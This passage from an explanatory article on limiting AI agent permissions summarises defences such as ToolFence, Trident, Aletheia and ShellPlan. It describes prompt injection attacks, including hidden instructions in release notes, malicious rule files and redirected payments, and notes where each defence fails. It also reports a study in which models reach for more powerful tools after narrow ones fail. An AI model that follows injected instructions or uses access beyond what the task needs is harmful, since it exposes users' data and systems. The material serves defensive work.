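Short-lived credentials also replace the year-long token. A proxy, a separate program between the agent and the services it uses, attaches a credential to each permitted request. The credential lasts 20 minutes, and the agent never sees it. Thakker warns that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "is a confused deputy waiting for instructions", so this one has to enforce the same limits on operations and destinations. If an agent does hold a short-lived token, a refresh token should not be stored with it, because a thief could use the refresh token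 to obtain new ones.

The whole policy expires after 90 days unless a named owner renews it. A developer reviews every proposal, and the proxy keeps a log that the agent can't change.

### What still gets through?

The table compares the two policies against three attacks.

| Attack | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes contain hidden instructions to steal passwords | The agent can search for passwords with the shell and send them anywhere | The agent has no tool for finding passwords and can't contact the attacker's address |
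| A new version of a genuine package contains malicious code | The code runs during the tests with the developer's access, and the agent then accepts it into the project | The code runs in the sandbox, and a developer decides whether to accept the update |
| An account that imitates the company's update bot sends the agent instructions | The agent starts work and may follow them | The agent doesn't start, because the account isn't on its list |

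Even under the narrow policy, poisoned release notes could lead the agent to skip a security fix or give the developer a misleading summary. The company could prevent misleading summaries by having ordinary software write them from a fixed template.

The compromised package is the most serious remaining problem. The sandbox protects the computer that runs the tests, but a developer who accepts the update puts the malicious code into the company's product. The developer may see only a new version number and hash. The code may also behave normally during the tests and go unnoticed for longer than the one-week wait.

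An attacker could also take over an account on the list or imitate the dependency agent itself. Developers used to accepting the agent's routine proposals might accept one from an account with a similar name, so the repository should check the proposer's account as carefully as the agent checks who started it.

### Checking arguments as well as tools

Many allowlists name the tools an agent may use but don't specify how it may use them. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. An attacker's hidden instructions tell the agent to pay the same amount to a different account. Both payments use the same tool, so a list of tool names would allow either one.

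ToolFence prevents this by limiting the arguments. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate language model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and where its sensitive arguments must come from. Some values must match the user's request exactly, while others may come from a particular source, such as the bill. Ordinary software then checks every call. In the payment example, it blocks the payment to the attacker's account because the recipient doesn't match. It also blocks a repeat of the genuine payment because the permission covers only one.

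Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks and prompt injection attacks. With the model Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 0%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a subset of 200 tests, tasks took 1.63 times as long as with no defence. An earlier defence called CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it completed only 43.1% of tasks and took almost 13 times as long.

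The argument checks provided much of the protection. On another set of tests with a different model, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system, and 24.0% succeeded without those checks. Removing the checks raised task completion by less than one percentage point.

An allowlist can also be too rigid. ToolFence lets the agent request a permission that the original plan left out, and a separate model reviews the request. Without this feature, slightly fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence.

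ToolFence did worst against long attacks that spread their instructions over several records. These succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. According to Li and colleagues, such attacks can make a malicious action look like a necessary step, which the reviewing model may then approve. Checking where a value came from also doesn't help if the source is wrong. In one banking test, the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The dependency agent has a similar problem with a compromised package, because the package's name and version do come from the registry.

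### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some actions are harmful only in combination. For example, several payments could each be below a limit but together exceed it. *Trident* (2026) presents a system whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done.

In its main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's emailed invoice. The agent may pay only after looking up the caterer in the company's records. It may then make one payment of up to $5,000, and only to the account in that record. An attacker can't redirect the payment by putting a different account number in the email, because the rule doesn't accept account numbers from the email.

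An administrator writes a root policy for all tasks, and a language model that receives no untrusted content writes a narrower policy for each task. If only the narrower policy forbids a call, the user can approve that exact call once, but nobody can approve a call that the root policy forbids. This suits the dependency agent because a tired developer could approve an unusual update but could not give the agent permission to publish software.

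Trident also limits how much untrusted text can influence the agent's plans. The planning model never receives the text. It can send questions about it to a second model, which has no permissions and can answer only from a fixed set of options. A yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit, and a choice among three suppliers up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the answers are limited to b bits in total, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action.

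This bound is proven, but it may offer little protection in practice. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and another 5 to 10 for signals such as whether an action had failed. An allowance of 24 bits would permit almost 17 million courses of action, and a single harmful one could do damage. In the main tests the limits were too high to have any effect, so the results came from hiding the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user.

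Trident still did well in tests on 45 new tasks, most of which an agent can't fully plan until it has read untrusted content. Across four models, it completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.9% to 68.1% for agents with no defence. Real users will fall between these extremes, probably closer to approving everything, because few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command.

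On AgentDojo, one of 909 attacks succeeded with one of the models, even when the user was careful. The attacker had told the agent to visit a web page, and the root policy let the agent do that in every task without approval. This was a small case of over-whitelisting, since few of those tasks probably required visiting a web page.

Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run on the new tasks, compared with at most about $0.05 without a defence. Under attack, it completed only 22% to 41% of the tasks in which untrusted content determined which actions the agent should take. The dependency agent has a more predictable job, so its rules can be simpler. For example, it could propose an update only after the tests have passed on a package with the same hash, which stops anyone from swapping the package after the tests. A limit of one proposal per package each night would stop an attacker from flooding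 the developers with proposals.

### Which permissions can go?

A company might leave a powerful tool on the allowlist, hoping the agent will use it only when necessary. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents are that careful. They created 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that read only the calendar or with one that could also read email and files.

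The researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with connection errors, and counted how often each model used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Some of these choices were reasonable, since a person might also try something else after two failures. But they show that an agent may use a powerful tool just because the usual one is temporarily unavailable. An attacker who can cause such failures might be able to exploit this. Removing the powerful tool works with any model, while Yang and colleagues found that prompt instructions helped only a little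 once tools began to fail.

A company could find out which permissions it can remove by repeating a task without them. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the rule files that contain instructions for how coding agents should work on a project. An attacker can hide instructions in these files. In one example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside computer first. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to that computer.

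Aletheia runs the task once with all the permissions and then again with each one removed in turn. Every run starts from the same files and has to pass the same tests. If the agent can still rename the function without connecting to the outside computer, it didn't need that permission, and Aletheia marks the rule file as suspicious. Aletheia detected all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking each file took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

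A false-alarm rate of 3.5% could still be a nuisance. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, Aletheia would flag about 35 harmless files for each malicious one. It could also miss an attack that uses only permissions the task needs.

The company could use the same approach on the dependency agent's own policy, by repeating a few past updates with one permission removed at a time. It would have to include rare kinds of update, which may need permissions that ordinary ones don't. The agent may also be able to do without either of two permissions but not both, so the company should test the final policy as a whole after removing several.

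### What if the agent needs a shell?

Some coding agents do work that is too varied for a handful of narrow tools. Li designed ShellPlan, an alternative to the usual command gate, for these agents. It reads a command once and turns it into a plan that lists the programs to run, their arguments and any files to write. It checks this plan and then starts the programs itself, so no shell can interpret the text differently.

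ShellPlan lists the permitted options and arguments for each approved tool. It rejects any command that contains anything else, including shell grammar it doesn't support, and refers the command to a person. An earlier version without these lists let through 32 of 55 harmful uses of approved tools. ShellPlan also never changes the sandbox, so approving a command can't weaken the sandbox's protection.

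ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases in Li's collection. In a separate test with ten models, Li compared ShellPlan with Roo Code's command gate and a second language model that judged each command.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.11 milliseconds |
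| Language-model judge | 6 | 87 | 6.06 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

ShellPlan was the safest and fastest of the three defences, but models completed the fewest tasks under it, partly because 40 of the 100 tasks deliberately asked for shell grammar it doesn't support. They completed 25 of those and 49 of the 60 ordinary tasks, compared with 53 of the ordinary tasks without a gate. The six stronger models completed all their ordinary tasks, rewriting commands or using other tools where necessary. The four smaller models were much worse at this and completed only 18 of their 40 tasks under ShellPlan, compared with 33 without a gate.

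Nobody in the test could approve the commands that ShellPlan refused. In normal use, a developer could approve some of them, so more tasks would finish, but this would also bring back the problem of inattentive approval. A company could instead send only the refused commands to the language-model judge. That would avoid most of the delay, but some attacks would probably get through.

How much ShellPlan interferes with an agent's work also depends on how the agent writes commands. Li tested it on commands from earlier coding sessions. ShellPlan allowed 343 of the 456 steps that only read files in one collection, but none of the 108 in another, because every command there began by changing folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

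The security results also warrant some caution. None of the 90 attacks succeeded, but a true success rate of up to 4% would be consistent with that result. Li also designed both ShellPlan and the tests. Two rounds of auditing found 14 security flaws in earlier versions, and a third found a remaining gap in an unusual case where the agent had permission to write files.

The dependency agent would still need its sandbox if it used ShellPlan. ShellPlan's guarantees cover 20 common tools whose behaviour Li could specify in advance. A project's tests can run any code, including code from the new package, so only the sandbox limits what they can do once they start.

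### Who may change the list?

A narrow allowlist is of little use if a program that shouldn't control it can widen it. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that a reply to an approval request could also change Claude Code's permission rules. They then worked out which changes an agent system can safely accept from a plugin or outside service trusted only to answer such requests.

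If the system doesn't record who wrote each rule, it has to treat every restriction as if the owner had written it. It can then accept a change only if every action it refused before is still refused afterwards. In symbols, if M(R) is the set of actions that the rules R refuse, and R′ is the new set of rules, the condition is

M(R′) ⊇ M(R)

The system can therefore let a security plugin add a restriction but not withdraw it later, because it can't tell whose restriction it is.

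If the system records who wrote each restriction, it can let each party remove only its own. It has to check each party's restrictions separately. Suppose the owner and a plugin both forbid the same action. If the owner's rule were deleted, the plugin's rule would still block the action. But if the plugin later withdrew its rule, the action would become possible against the owner's wishes.

Fei and colleagues proved that no safe system with the same records can accept more than these conditions allow. The conditions must cover everything that uses the rules, including the sandbox. Some sandboxes treat allow rules as a list of internet addresses that programs may contact, so adding a rule can by itself remove a restriction.

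When a user chooses "always allow", some systems save a rule that covers many similar commands and let it override an earlier refusal. According to Fei and colleagues, saving an approval is safe only if the saved rule can never override a refusal or if it covers only the exact call the user saw.

The researchers' theory correctly predicted whether the owner's restrictions would survive in 13 permission designs from ten agent systems. They recorded five of the predictions before running the systems. The repair should also cause little disruption, since only two of the 2,227 plugins they examined sent changes to the rules, and both would keep working.

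Authorship records also make it easier to remove a plugin, because the system can delete every rule the plugin added without touching an identical one that the owner wrote. For the dependency agent, the company should keep these records and the policy outside the project's files so that neither the agent nor a new package can edit them.

In a large organisation, the person who runs an agent may not be responsible for the data it uses. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) propose that the data's owner set an upper limit on access, which the agent's own policy can only narrow. Their system also filters the data before the agent sees it. They work at Redpanda, which has a commercial version.

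The evaluation covered 3,621 trials with four models. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% for agents that had only written instructions to 0.2% with the system. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the tasks completed without the system had also exposed protected data. The share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by an estimated 21.8 percentage points. The system couldn't prevent every leak, and in four answers the model worked out an exact protected value that it had never seen.

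### Permissions that combine

Even if every agent has a narrow policy, several agents together may do something that none should do alone. Suppose the company adds a second agent that reviews proposed updates and a third that publishes approved software. The first can't approve its own proposals, the second can't edit code, and the third publishes only what the second has approved. But if the second agent relies on the first one's summary, a single poisoned document could lead the first to propose a bad update, the second to approve it, and the third to publish it to customers.

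In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss risky combinations, and proposes mapping which agents can influence which others. One agent may be able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The review then covers an agent's own permissions and everything it could reach through other agents.

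A map of every possible influence would be too crowded to be useful, so Parisel keeps only the links that span distant or sensitive parts of the organisation. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

Here D is the depth in the organisation's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity score from 1 to 2. If the only unit that contains both is the whole company, D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. If they belong to the same department, D is at least 1 and the distance is at most 0.25.

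The security team chooses the minimum distance at which a link counts. A threshold of 0.5 would show influence between departments, such as finance and engineering. But it would miss the three agents in this example, which can publish software together, if all their permissions were within engineering. To catch them, the team would need a lower threshold, which would add many harmless links to the map. Parisel offers a theory and a design procedure but does not measure how many dangerous combinations the procedure would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

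The company can break the chain in this example without a map. It can require a person to approve each release, or have the reviewing agent examine the package and ignore the first agent's summary. The second option is weaker because the package could also contain hidden instructions.

Limiting combined actions is still a generally unsolved problem. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named it as one of the field's two main gaps, along with checking each action when the agent takes it. They also recommend that when one agent passes work to another, the second should never receive more authority than the first had.

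### Logs, expiry and revocation

Logs let the company see what the agent does with its permissions. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every important action to a person who authorised it, and to challenge it afterwards. For the dependency agent, each entry should record who or what started the run, the tool and its arguments, the destination, the rule that allowed the call, and the document or registry entry that prompted it. The log should also include refused calls, because a sudden run of refusals may be the first sign that somebody is trying to misuse the agent.

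These records are less useful if several agents share a credential, because a shared credential behind a proxy makes every agent look the same in the logs, Thakker told Zorz. The program that checks the calls should write the log, since an agent under an attacker's influence might leave things out of a log it wrote itself.

The 90-day expiry date gives the owner a reason to read the log. If the agent hasn't used a permission in that time, the owner can test whether the agent still needs it. Unlike the old exclusions in SigmaHQ, a forgotten rule with an expiry date stops working, and anyone who still needs it will complain.

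The agent might stop installing security fixes if the policy expires while its owner is on holiday. The company should send a warning well before the expiry date and name a second person who can renew the policy. The policy should not renew automatically, because the expiry date would then have no effect.

Millstone and colleagues' design also refuses any request that nobody approves or denies in time. Otherwise, a request caused by an attack could wait in a queue for weeks until somebody approved it without remembering why it was there.

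If the company suspects an attack, it may need to withdraw the agent's authority at once. It should stop issuing credentials, revoke those still in use, and test that they no longer work, as Cline now does. It also needs to cancel pending proposals, remove any rules the agent or its plugins added, and delete the agent's account from other systems' allowlists. If somebody forgets to revoke a short-lived token, it will expire within 20 minutes, which limits the damage. But revocation can't undo changes that developers have already accepted, so they should use the log to find and recheck every update the agent proposed during the suspected attack.
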